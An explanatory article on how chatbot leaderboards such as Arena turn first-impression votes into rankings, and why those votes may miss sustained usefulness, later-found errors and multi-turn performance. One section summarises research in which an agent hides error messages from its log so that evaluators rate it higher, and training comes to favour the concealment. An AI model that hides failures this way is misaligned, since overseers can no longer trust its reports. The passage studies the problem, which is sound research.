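# First-impression votes and sustained usefulness in judging chatbots

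## What does a vote on a chatbot leaderboard record?

A chatbot leaderboard is a public ranking of conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some leaderboards score the systems on fixed sets of questions with known answers. Others rely on votes. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed systems side by side, and picks the one they prefer. The operator uses a large number of these votes to calculate a score for each language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies.

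The best-known voting site is Arena. By Arena's own account, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley created it. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and it became a company in 2025. At the site's launch, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) ranked nine models using 4,700 votes from about a week. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text-chat leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes.

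People usually vote soon after reading a chatbot's answer. Someone using a chatbot for real work also asks for changes, acts on the answer, and sometimes finds out a week later that it was wrong. AI companies and their customers use the rankings to choose between models, so it matters whether these early judgments are a fair guide to how useful a model is over time. That depends partly on what people base each vote on.

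### One battle

Arena calls a comparison a battle. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, describes the steps. Suppose a tenant wants an email asking the landlord to fix a boiler. The tenant types the request into a text box, two anonymous models answer, and the tenant votes for one of the replies. Arena then shows the models' names.

A tenant who likes both drafts equally can vote "tie", and one who likes neither can vote "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The tenant can also send both models another message, such as a request for a firmer tone, and vote after reading the new drafts. That vote would follow two turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. The paper describes extra turns as a way for an undecided user to settle on a winner. A user who already has a favourite has little reason to continue.

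The method depends on voters not knowing which models they are judging. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names are shown count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also used keyword filters to remove conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, because the test is no longer blind if a chatbot identifies itself.

Zheng and colleagues point out that it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended replies, which leaves human judges. Those judges are strangers with no common marking scale, so Chiang and colleagues asked them only which of two replies was better, rather than for a mark out of ten. Voters decide what "better" means. Arena's *How It Works* tells them to choose the answer that "best fits your needs". The leaderboard counts a tenant's vote the same whether the tenant chose an email because it was more polite or because it got the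 law right.

### From votes to scores

Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts each player's score after every game. It later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates all the scores together from the whole record of wins and losses. Chiang and colleagues give the reason as better statistical estimation. The model assigns each competitor a strength, written ξ, and assumes that

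P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

If the two chatbots are equally strong, the probability that A wins is one half, and it rises towards one as A's lead in strength grows. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

Leaderboards then stretch the strengths onto the scale familiar from chess. In a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, spell out the convention: a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. With R for the score on that scale, the formula becomes

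P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose A wins 60 of its 100 battles against B. The odds are 1.5 to 1, which correspond to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B beats C at the same odds, B is rated another 70 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. A site can therefore rank 427 models without staging battles between all 90,951 possible pairs. This assumes that each model has a single strength that is the same for every user and every prompt. Chiang and colleagues accept that real win rates need not fit the formula exactly, and they chose error estimates that remain valid when they don't.

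Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so the operator has to choose a reference point for the scale. In 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* did this by fixing the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, in its "High" setting, ranked seventh with 1,503. The 24-point gap means that voters would prefer Gemini in 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.06)), or about 53.4%, of battles with a clear winner.

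| Gap in points | Predicted win rate of the higher model | Pair with this gap, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | First and second place |
| 24 | 53.4% | First and seventh place |
| 100 | 64.0% | |
| 222 | 78.2% | First place and Granite 4.1 8B, a small, cheap model |
| 400 | 90.9% | |

Arena also applies style control, a correction for differences in length and formatting, so these percentages describe replies that are alike in those respects. The percentages also have sampling error. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on the leaderboard, and a model typically has more. In 1,000 battles between two equally good models, chance can easily move the winner's share by three percentage points, which is most of the distance between first and seventh place. This is why Arena publishes a range of plausible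 ranks beside each model's position.

Collecting more votes reduces the sampling error but doesn't show how strongly voters felt. A voter who finds one email slightly crisper and a voter who finds the other email legally disastrous each give the first email one win. A win rate of 53.4% could come from voters who see hardly any difference between two models, or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences.

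### How much conversation a vote covers

A vote on a chatbot leaderboard usually records very little. In the original Arena data, from April 2023 to January 2024, a typical voter compared two short texts. Chiang and colleagues counted 243,329 conversations with an average of 1.3 turns each. Since every conversation has at least one turn, no more than about a third can have had a second. The average reply was 269 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or perhaps 200 words of English.

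LMArena's figures for mid-2025 are more detailed. On its redesigned site, 17.76% of new prompts were multi-turn. This figure counts only the first vote from each session (one continuous conversation on the site), so that a few very talkative users could not dominate it. About 70% of all votes were the first in their session, so a little under three in five votes came after a single turn at the start of a session.

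Single turns dominate even more on Compar:IA, which the French government launched publicly in October 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 votes with a clear winner, and 88.7% of them followed one turn. If anything, this sample overstates how long conversations ran before a vote, because the researchers kept only the last vote when a user voted more than once in a conversation. In 11.2% of their slightly larger starting sample, the user went on talking after the vote the researchers kept, so that vote could not reflect anything the user learned from the later turns.

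These are three different measures (an average, a share of opening votes, a share of decisive votes) from sites with different users, so they cannot show whether conversations have grown longer since 2023.

Some of the brevity surely comes from the questions, many of which need only one answer. The interface has also encouraged short conversations. In the 2023 version, users could keep chatting after they voted, but they could now see the models' names, and Zheng and colleagues used no votes from that point on. Each conversation could therefore yield only one useful vote, and casting it was a natural place to stop. Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, complained that voting in effect ended the conversation, and urged the operators to encourage longer ones. Lambert also noticed many prompts like "What are you" from people trying to work out which model they had been given, and voting was the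 quickest way for them to find out.

On 27 May 2025 LMArena launched a new interface that lets users continue a chat after voting. A vote still reveals the two models' names, but the site then draws two new models for the next message. According to LMArena, both new models receive the winning reply in the chat history. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the reply from its own side of the screen.

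The tenant in the earlier example votes for model B's draft and then asks for it to mention that there is a baby in the flat. Models C and D now replace B and each revise its email, and the tenant's second vote records which of them did a better job. Nobody finds out how well B would have revised its own draft. A user can therefore have a long session on the site without using any one model for long. One session in the 2025 data ran to 118 votes, and a model that appeared in it may have written only one reply.

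Another change in 2026 brought battles closer to ordinary use. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that since March the site has converted 10% of direct chats, in which users talk with a model they have chosen, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May. The battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. As a result, a larger share of votes probably now comes from people doing some real work, which the mid-2025 figures do not reflect. But the battle still interrupts the user's direct chat, and Arena (2026) explains that the site returns them to it after they vote.

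### What people take the scores to mean

Arena introduces its text leaderboard with a fairly modest question: which model is best at "everyday chat"? Broader claims appear elsewhere. In conference slides, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying that real users are needed to measure "the real utility of AI". The same month, LMArena (2026) announced that AI labs trusted it as a gold standard for "real-world model performance".

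Preference, satisfaction and utility are different things, and a battle records only preference. Zilinskas and colleagues write that arena rankings measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability. They add that Compar:IA describes its own ranking in the same terms. This narrower description fits the procedure better, because the tenant states a preference between two emails and nobody later asks whether the landlord fixed the boiler. Arena now also scores whole working sessions, on a separate leaderboard that opened in June 2026.

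The wider reading matters because developers act on the scores, often before the public has heard of the model. Arena's policy lets them enter several unreleased versions under codenames and receive the results privately. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 this way under the name "summit". LMArena had carried out more than 300 such evaluations by April 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Arena tells its users that their feedback can influence "which models move forward", so votes may help decide which version of a chatbot developers release.

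After release, a high rank is good publicity. Lambert argued in 2024 that for many established companies, entering a model was more a public-relations exercise than a way to learn, because the leaderboard gave so little detail about what to improve. A year later, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". Businesses that buy AI are also part of the audience. LMArena said one reason it raised $150 million was that these businesses need to know which models perform best for them.

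### Usefulness over a whole task

A business that uses leaderboard votes to choose a model presumably wants to know how useful the model will be over months of work. Most of these votes are first-impression judgments, made after reading a reply but before relying on it or checking it. There are exceptions, because a voter can run the code or look up a date before voting.

*Sustained usefulness* is the benefit a user gets over a whole task or period of use, minus the time spent on corrections and the harm from errors found later. Suppose a shopkeeper has a chatbot draft the weekly orders to suppliers. If this saves two hours of typing a week and the shopkeeper spends half an hour correcting the drafts, the chatbot's sustained usefulness is an hour and a half a week, minus any losses from wrong orders the shopkeeper misses.

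*Follow-through* means carrying a task to a finished result, including acting on the user's corrections. For example, a user planning a dinner mentions in the third message that one guest cannot eat nuts. A chatbot with good follow-through replaces the almond tart on the menu, takes almonds off the shopping list, and does not bring them back when the user later asks for a different starter.

A *later-discovered error* is a mistake that a user finds in a reply only after judging it. For example, a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula to add up a family's monthly bills, but the formula leaves out the last row. The total looks plausible and the explanation is clear, and the family finds the mistake only when the rent payment bounces three weeks later.

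## What can a voter not know when the vote is cast?

The family whose spreadsheet formula left out a row could have found the mistake on the first day by adding up the bills by hand, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a contract may never find out whether the advice was good. Economists studying ordinary shopping have named this difference.

### Three kinds of quality

*Advertising as Information* (1974) distinguishes search qualities from experience qualities, as Nelson had first done in 1970. Buyers can check a *search quality*, such as the style of a dress, before they pay. They learn an *experience quality*, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence qualities*, which buyers find hard to judge even after use.

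Car repairs are a standard example. According to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), customers can typically tell afterwards whether a repair was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. If a garage replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the car runs and the customer sees nothing unusual except a high bill.

A chatbot's reply has qualities of all three kinds:

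| Kind of quality | When the user can judge it | Examples in a chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Search | On reading | Tone, length, layout, whether it addresses the question |
| Experience | After using it | Whether code copes with real data, whether a recipe works, whether the chatbot acts on corrections |
| Credence | Perhaps never | Whether a legal threat was necessary, whether a different investment would have suited the user better |

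The tenant with the broken boiler can see at once which of two emails is shorter and more polite. If the landlord then sends a plumber, the tenant learns that the email was good enough. But if the email threatened legal action, the tenant will probably never know whether a friendlier one would have worked just as well.

The boundaries depend on who is judging and how much effort they make. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Similarly, a programmer may spot a bug that other voters would miss. A voter who runs the code before voting turns an experience quality into a search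 quality.

Sellers can make checking easier. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A link to a source similarly helps a user check a chatbot's reply, provided the user opens it. An assurance alone is much less useful. Nelson observes that the makers of a stomach remedy have a reason to call it the most soothing even if it is the least, and a chatbot can add "I have double-checked these figures" to a wrong total as easily as to a right one.

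Nelson argues that the buyer's main power over experience qualities is choosing whether to buy again. Someone who dislikes one brand of tuna tries another. Arena's anonymous battles take most of this power away. Because the models' names are hidden, a voter whom a model let down last week cannot hold that against it this week. Anonymity keeps brand loyalty from influencing the vote, but it also shields models from a bad reputation they have earned.

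Customers outside the voting sites know whose model they are using, but that doesn't help them judge credence qualities, which buyers can't verify even after use. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) compares paid language-model services to goods with such qualities, and argues that providers have significant financial incentives to exploit what their customers can't verify.

### Judging from part of what happened

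*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It studies preference training, in which developers adjust a model so that people rate its behaviour more highly, but drops the usual assumption that those people see everything the model did. In one of its examples, users give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down without seeing the web pages it read.

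Let s stand for everything that happens during a task, and let G(s) be its *return*, the total value of those events to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only o, the observable part of s. From this they form a belief B(s′ | o), the probability they give to each possible history s′ after seeing o. The return they expect is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible histories. When the evaluator compares two histories, s₁ and s₂, the probability that they prefer the first is

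P(s₁ over s₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(G_obs(s₂) − G_obs(s₁)))).

The constant β measures how consistently they pick the option they expect to be better. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with expected return in place of a model's strength.

Lang and colleagues show that a training system built on the false assumption that evaluators see everything will learn G_obs in place of G. Their result covers cases in which the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The argument applies fairly directly to leaderboards. If voters choose according to G_obs, a model's score estimates how good its replies look to them. More votes would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to G.

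A vote on a piece of text has this problem too. The voter can read all of the text but doesn't see whether its statements are true or what will happen when someone acts on them, and G depends on both.

The gap disappears if an evaluator knows exactly how the AI tends to behave and reasons perfectly about the consequences. Such an evaluator would get the AI's average return right even without watching it work. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and a voter comparing two anonymous models is about as far from it as an evaluator can be.

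### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A *policy*, written π, is an AI system's rule for choosing what to do. Let J(π) be the average return it really achieves and J_obs(π) the average return that evaluators think it achieves. Evaluators sometimes rate a history too highly and sometimes not highly enough. Lang and colleagues average these two errors separately, as the overestimation error E⁺(π) and the underestimation error E⁻(π), so that

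J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: evaluators overestimate the policy by more than they overestimate the reference, and it looks better to them. E⁺ and J_obs are both higher.
- *Overjustification*: evaluators underestimate the policy by less than they underestimate the reference, but it achieves less. E⁻ and J are both lower.

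Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

The paper's main theorem is that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs − J is larger. That difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so the policy that looks best must have a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

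In one of the paper's examples, an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) must install a graphics driver and then a software package called CUDA. The evaluator sees only a log of messages, and the agent can add a command that hides any error message. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully earns 10 more. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses, say, 1 more. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time.

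An agent that logs everything ends with 11 points or −4, an average of 3.5. An agent that hides errors ends with 11 or −5, an average of 3. But after a hidden failure, the log doesn't mention CUDA. An evaluator who thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the driver (1 point) or concealed a failure (−5) will expect −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. The concealing agent then looks worth 4.5 points on average to this evaluator, so training favours concealment. Honest logging would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure of a cover-up.

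More suspicion does not always help. In the paper's other example, installing the NumPy package leaves no message if it succeeds, unless the agent prints a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose again that the installation works half the time, and that the evaluator values the long log at minus 1 point. If the evaluator thinks there is less than a 30% chance that silence means success, training produces an agent that prints the log, which is overjustification. Above 30%, the agent does best by skipping the installation and letting the evaluator assume that it worked.

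Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending an hour with an adviser going over last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps. A chatbot that pads a simple answer with paragraphs of reasoning to show that it was careful may be doing something similar.

A developer who knew what evaluators believed could try to correct for those beliefs, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops models of them. In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The correction has limits even in principle. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command, so a developer can infer from the evaluator's choices only an average of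 how much they value the two outcomes.

This analysis assumes that evaluators consider every possible history and calculate an expected return. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't do this. The theorem shows that these failures can occur solely because evaluators have a limited view, but experiments are needed to find out how often they occur in trained chatbots.

### What a hidden flaw costs

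The gap between how good a reply looks and what it is worth can be large even when nobody hides anything. Take two imaginary models that do the same kind of job, such as writing spreadsheet formulas. Let b be the minutes a reply saves, q the probability that it contains a hidden flaw, and c the minutes the flaw costs once someone finds it. The average value of a task to the user, in minutes, is

V = b − qc.

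Model A wins 60% of its battles with model B, a lead of about 70 points. Both models save 15 minutes a task, and a flaw costs an hour. A's replies contain a flaw 20% of the time and B's 5% of the time. Then

V_A = 15 − 0.20 × 60 = 3 and V_B = 15 − 0.05 × 60 = 12.

Over 100 tasks, A saves its user 5 hours and B saves 20. Voters who judge by reading the answers cannot see the flaws, so A's lead in votes must come from something else, such as a clearer explanation.

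A clearer explanation may of course save time too. In general, A is the more useful model when

b_A − b_B > (q_A − q_B) × c.

The left side is the extra time that A saves, and the right side is the extra time lost to its flaws, which is 0.15 × 60, or 9 minutes, in this example. If the two models save equal time, B is better overall whenever flaws waste any time. If A saves 18 minutes and B saves 15, the two sides are equal when 3 = 0.15c, so B is better overall once each flaw wastes more than 20 minutes.

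| Cost of a flaw (minutes) | Value of A, 18 − 0.20c | Value of B, 15 − 0.05c | More useful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 14.5 | A |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | Neither |
| 60 | 6 | 12 | B |
| 120 | −6 | 9 | B |

Either of two models can rank higher depending on the job, even if their votes and error rates stay the same, because a wrong figure in a tax return can take days to fix, while a clumsy line in a birthday poem takes a minute or two.

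The average time lost per flaw can also hide rare but serious flaws. In the earlier case where both models save 15 minutes, 19 flaws out of 20 might waste only 10 minutes each, while the other wastes 1,010 minutes, or about 17 hours. The average would still be an hour, but a user of model A would meet a serious flaw only about once in 100 tasks. Until then, A would seem to save about 13 minutes a task and B about 14.5, a difference few people would notice. Some users could work with A for months before they had any reason to regret it.

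### Catching mistakes early

In these sums, users discover a flaw only after it has done its damage. Suppose a two-minute check catches 80% of flaws, and each flaw it catches takes five minutes to fix. The average time lost to a flaw then falls from 60 minutes to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 minutes. If both models save 15 minutes a task before subtracting the time for checks and flaws, the net saving is now 15 − 2 − 0.20 × 16 = 9.8 minutes a task for A and 12.2 minutes for B.

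B is still ahead, but A would now need to save only 2.4 extra minutes to overtake it, down from 9. Checking saves A's user nearly 7 minutes a task but B's user only 12 seconds, so a user who knew the error rates might sensibly stop checking B.

Users don't usually know them, and they differ in how much they check.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they check selectively, and 11% said they don't check at all. One participant checks only when the answers "seem wrong or unclear to me", which is a poor way to catch mistakes in fluent, well-organised replies. If users skip checking A's replies because they are polished, but check B's because they are plainer, A is back to 3 minutes a task while B keeps its 12.2.

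### Errors over many steps

Many jobs consist of a chain of steps, and small differences in reliability then grow quickly. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. For a job of 20 steps,

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps, H, at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

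H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 99% reliable per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that is 95% reliable has about the same chance of completing 14.

Votes on single steps would barely show this difference, even if voters spotted every error. In a battle between these two models, exactly one reply would be wrong 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.9%, of the time. If voters always rejected the wrong reply and otherwise chose at random, the more reliable model would win 52% of the votes, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 14 points. The gap between first and seventh place on Arena's leaderboard of November 2026 was larger.

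The calculation assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before and that the model never recovers from an error. They then tested models on a deliberately simple task. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list it had been given, and added the number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

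Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a forecast based on first-turn accuracy would have been too optimistic. This was partly because the conversation grew longer, but the models also made more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

Differences in reliability between tasks have the opposite effect, raising the share of long jobs a model completes. Suppose a model is perfect on half its tasks and 90% reliable per step on the rest. Its average per-step reliability is 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step jobs, compared with 36% for a model that is 95% reliable on every task, because its errors are concentrated in the hard tasks.

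This makes it hard to tell from success rates alone how failures arise. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord) later concluded that the failure rate probably falls during a task. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same apparent decline.

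Zhao also gave models the same chain of sums at two lengths. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model showed a larger drop at greater lengths. At least for these models, someone judging by the short task would overestimate how well they do the same steps in a long one.

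The assumption that errors are never repaired also matters a great deal. If the user or the model catches and repairs 80% of errors before the next step, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.8% for one model and from 95% to 99% for the other. Their chances of finishing 20 steps correctly become 96% and 82%, which narrows the gap between them from 46 percentage points to 14. The weaker model still needs about five times as many repairs, and someone has to watch each step to make them. A user who leaves an agent to work alone sees only the finished result, where an error made at step three may be hard to detect after seventeen more steps.

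## Does the preferred model change as a conversation goes on?

In a longer conversation, a voter can learn some experience qualities, which show only through use, before voting. For example, a tenant who asks for a firmer email finds out whether each chatbot can change the tone without dropping the request to fix the boiler. If some models are better at this than others, votes cast late in a conversation should favour different models from votes cast after one reply.

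### Votes after the first

LMArena looked for such a difference in votes cast on its new interface up to late July 2025. It numbered the votes in each session and calculated the leaderboard twice, once from first votes alone and once from all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Win rates followed a similar pattern. After the first vote, the Gemini models, o3 and o4-mini won less often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often, and chatgpt-4o-latest's win rate barely changed.

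About 70% of votes are first votes, so comparing the two leaderboards shows only part of the change. A model's overall score is roughly 0.7 times its first-vote score plus 0.3 times its later-vote score. A model that scores 20 points lower in later votes than in first votes would therefore lose only about 6 points overall.

LMArena took Claude's result as a sign of "strong performance in longer conversations", but the data can't show this because the site switches models after every vote and keeps the winning reply in the conversation. Users therefore don't have a long conversation with Claude itself, and a later win usually shows that Claude can take over from another model.

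To find out how much the inherited text mattered, LMArena looked at battles in which the previous winning reply came from a Gemini model. In these battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less between the first and second votes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. LMArena suggests that Gemini models do better when they continue from Gemini text. If so, part of their decline comes from the site switching models, and someone who used Gemini throughout would not experience that part.

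Another possible explanation is that the users in these battles, who had just chosen a Gemini reply, like the way Gemini models write and are therefore more likely to choose one again. LMArena's filter selects for these users as well as for familiar text, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. In the same test on OpenAI's models, win rates sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so neither explanation seems to apply to every developer.

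People who stay for a second vote may also differ from other users in their tasks and tastes. At most about 43% of sessions include a second vote, because every 100 votes come from about 70 sessions, which leaves only 30 later votes. The true share is probably much lower, since a few sessions contain dozens of votes.

A voting site can give people more time with one model by letting them continue with the one whose reply they preferred. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a site that prompts users to switch to the winning model after a comparison but does not force them to.

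### The same request with and without earlier turns

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) removed the problem of differing users and inherited text by running a controlled test with an AI judge instead of voters. Each model answered the same request twice, once with no earlier conversation and once at the end of a conversation with up to eight user messages on related subjects. For example, a request to describe a winning play as a sports commentator followed a question about memorable plays in sports history. GPT-4 had written all the earlier replies, so every model inherited the same text.

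The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each answer with GPT-4's answer to the request alone. The middle columns give the percentage of comparisons that each model won, after a correction for length. For the last column, the judge compared each model's late answer with that same model's answer to the request alone.

| Model | Request alone | Same request after earlier turns | Late answer beats the model's own standalone answer |
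|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6% | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0% | 68.2% | 41.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 52.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | 53.2% |

GPT-5 Chat came first in both columns, but its lead over GPT-4.1 shrank from 5.1 percentage points in the first to 1 in the second. The order of the ten models changed only where two neighbours had been less than two points apart. Someone choosing between a strong and a weak model would have made the same decision from either column, but the second shows that the differences among the top three were smaller than they looked in the first.

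Nine of the ten models gave worse answers late in a conversation than they gave to the same request alone. Comparing a model's answers with GPT-4's doesn't always give the same result as comparing its late answers with its standalone ones. GPT-5 Nano kept its score against GPT-4, but its late answers won only 41% of the comparisons with its standalone answers. This may be partly because only the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for length.

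Graf and colleagues also found that training could improve multi-turn performance while barely changing single-turn performance. They trained a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, on 10,000 extra conversations. Its score on standalone requests rose only from 23.9% to 25.6%, but its score on the same requests late in a conversation roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 20.7%. When they cut the extra conversations down to one turn each, the standalone score was about 25.5%, but the late-conversation score reached only 16.9%. Nearly two thirds of the late-conversation improvement therefore came from adding chat data, even if it was single-turn, and the rest apparently came from the conversations being longer. Each figure is from a single run, so some of that remainder may be due to chance.

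The test is easy in one respect, because each request makes sense by itself and a model can answer it well while ignoring everything that came before. But a diner who mentions a nut allergy in the third message needs the model to remember it in later replies. Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models are less accurate when a task's instructions arrive over several turns.

When Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4's earlier replies with weaker ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ranking of the six Olmo versions they tested did not change. But all six belong to one model family, and LMArena's results suggest that some families may be more affected than others by earlier replies that another model wrote.

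### Correcting for style

Voters may also judge differently as a conversation goes on. They can see a neat layout at a glance, but they need time to notice that a chatbot keeps ignoring a correction. Style control measures the connection between layout and winning, so it could help test whether layout matters less in later votes.

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, noted that GPT-4o-mini ranked higher on the site, and Claude lower, than people's everyday experience suggested. LMSYS corrected the scores for reply length and for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists, and the ranking changed.

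The method adds extra terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. With one style feature, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A − γΔ)).

Here ξ_A and ξ_B are the strengths of the two models, as before. Δ is how much more of the feature A's reply contains than B's, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much such differences usually vary between battles. γ is how strongly the feature is linked with winning, estimated from the votes along with the strengths. One extra standard deviation of the feature multiplies A's odds of winning by e^γ. Each further feature adds its own γΔ term.

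In the French Compar:IA data, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for other formatting and for which model wrote the reply. If two models were equally strong, the one that always used that much more bold text would win 54% of their battles. Without style control, its rating would be about 30 points higher than the other model's.

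Style control can change a model's rank substantially. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th on raw votes to first, and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

It is harder to say which ranking is better. The correction removes a bias if bold text sways voters whatever the reply says, but it takes away credit the model earned if good answers also tend to have a clear structure. Highly rated models on Compar:IA use more formatting, which fits both explanations, and the corrected ranking was not measurably closer to the results of capability tests. Arena gives a similar warning about a later version that also corrects for emotional tone, since a positive tone may go with better answers.

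### Bold text in longer conversations

Zilinskas and colleagues next compared votes cast after one turn with votes cast after several, across 116 models. On Compar:IA, unlike on Arena's redesigned site, the same two models stay in a conversation until the user votes, so a user who votes after several turns has talked with both models throughout.

When the analysis included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in single-turn votes and 7.4% higher odds in multi-turn votes. These are advantages of 46 and 12 points on the leaderboard scale. Headings and code blocks also mattered less in longer conversations. The link between lists and winning changed little, and the small link between emoji and winning grew stronger.

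Long replies tend to contain more bold text, so the researchers also fitted a joint model that included length and language. Its estimates of the change in odds per standard deviation were:

| Feature | After one turn | After several turns | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% | Yes |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% | Yes |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% | No |
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.2% | +13.7% | No |

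The vocabulary measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words in a moving 50-word window, so it depends little on length. The link between vocabulary and winning hardly changed, while the link between bold text and winning almost disappeared. Voters can notice bold text before reading a word, but they have to read a reply to notice its vocabulary.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings help voters most when they have little other information about the models. After several turns, voters have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. The idea draws on research into teaching materials, where a review of 103 studies found that highlighting the important parts helps people learn. That review did not find that the benefit depended on how much learners already knew, so the idea that formatting helps less in longer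 conversations is the researchers' own inference.

The result does not show that talking for longer makes people care less about bold text, because users choose whether to continue. Suppose that 30 of 100 voters always pick the reply with more bold text and vote after the first turn. The other 70 ignore bold text, and 20 of them ask a follow-up question before voting. The bolder reply gets 55 of the 80 single-turn votes (69%), made up of all 30 from the first group and half of the other 50. It gets only half of the 20 multi-turn votes, even though no voter's preference has changed.

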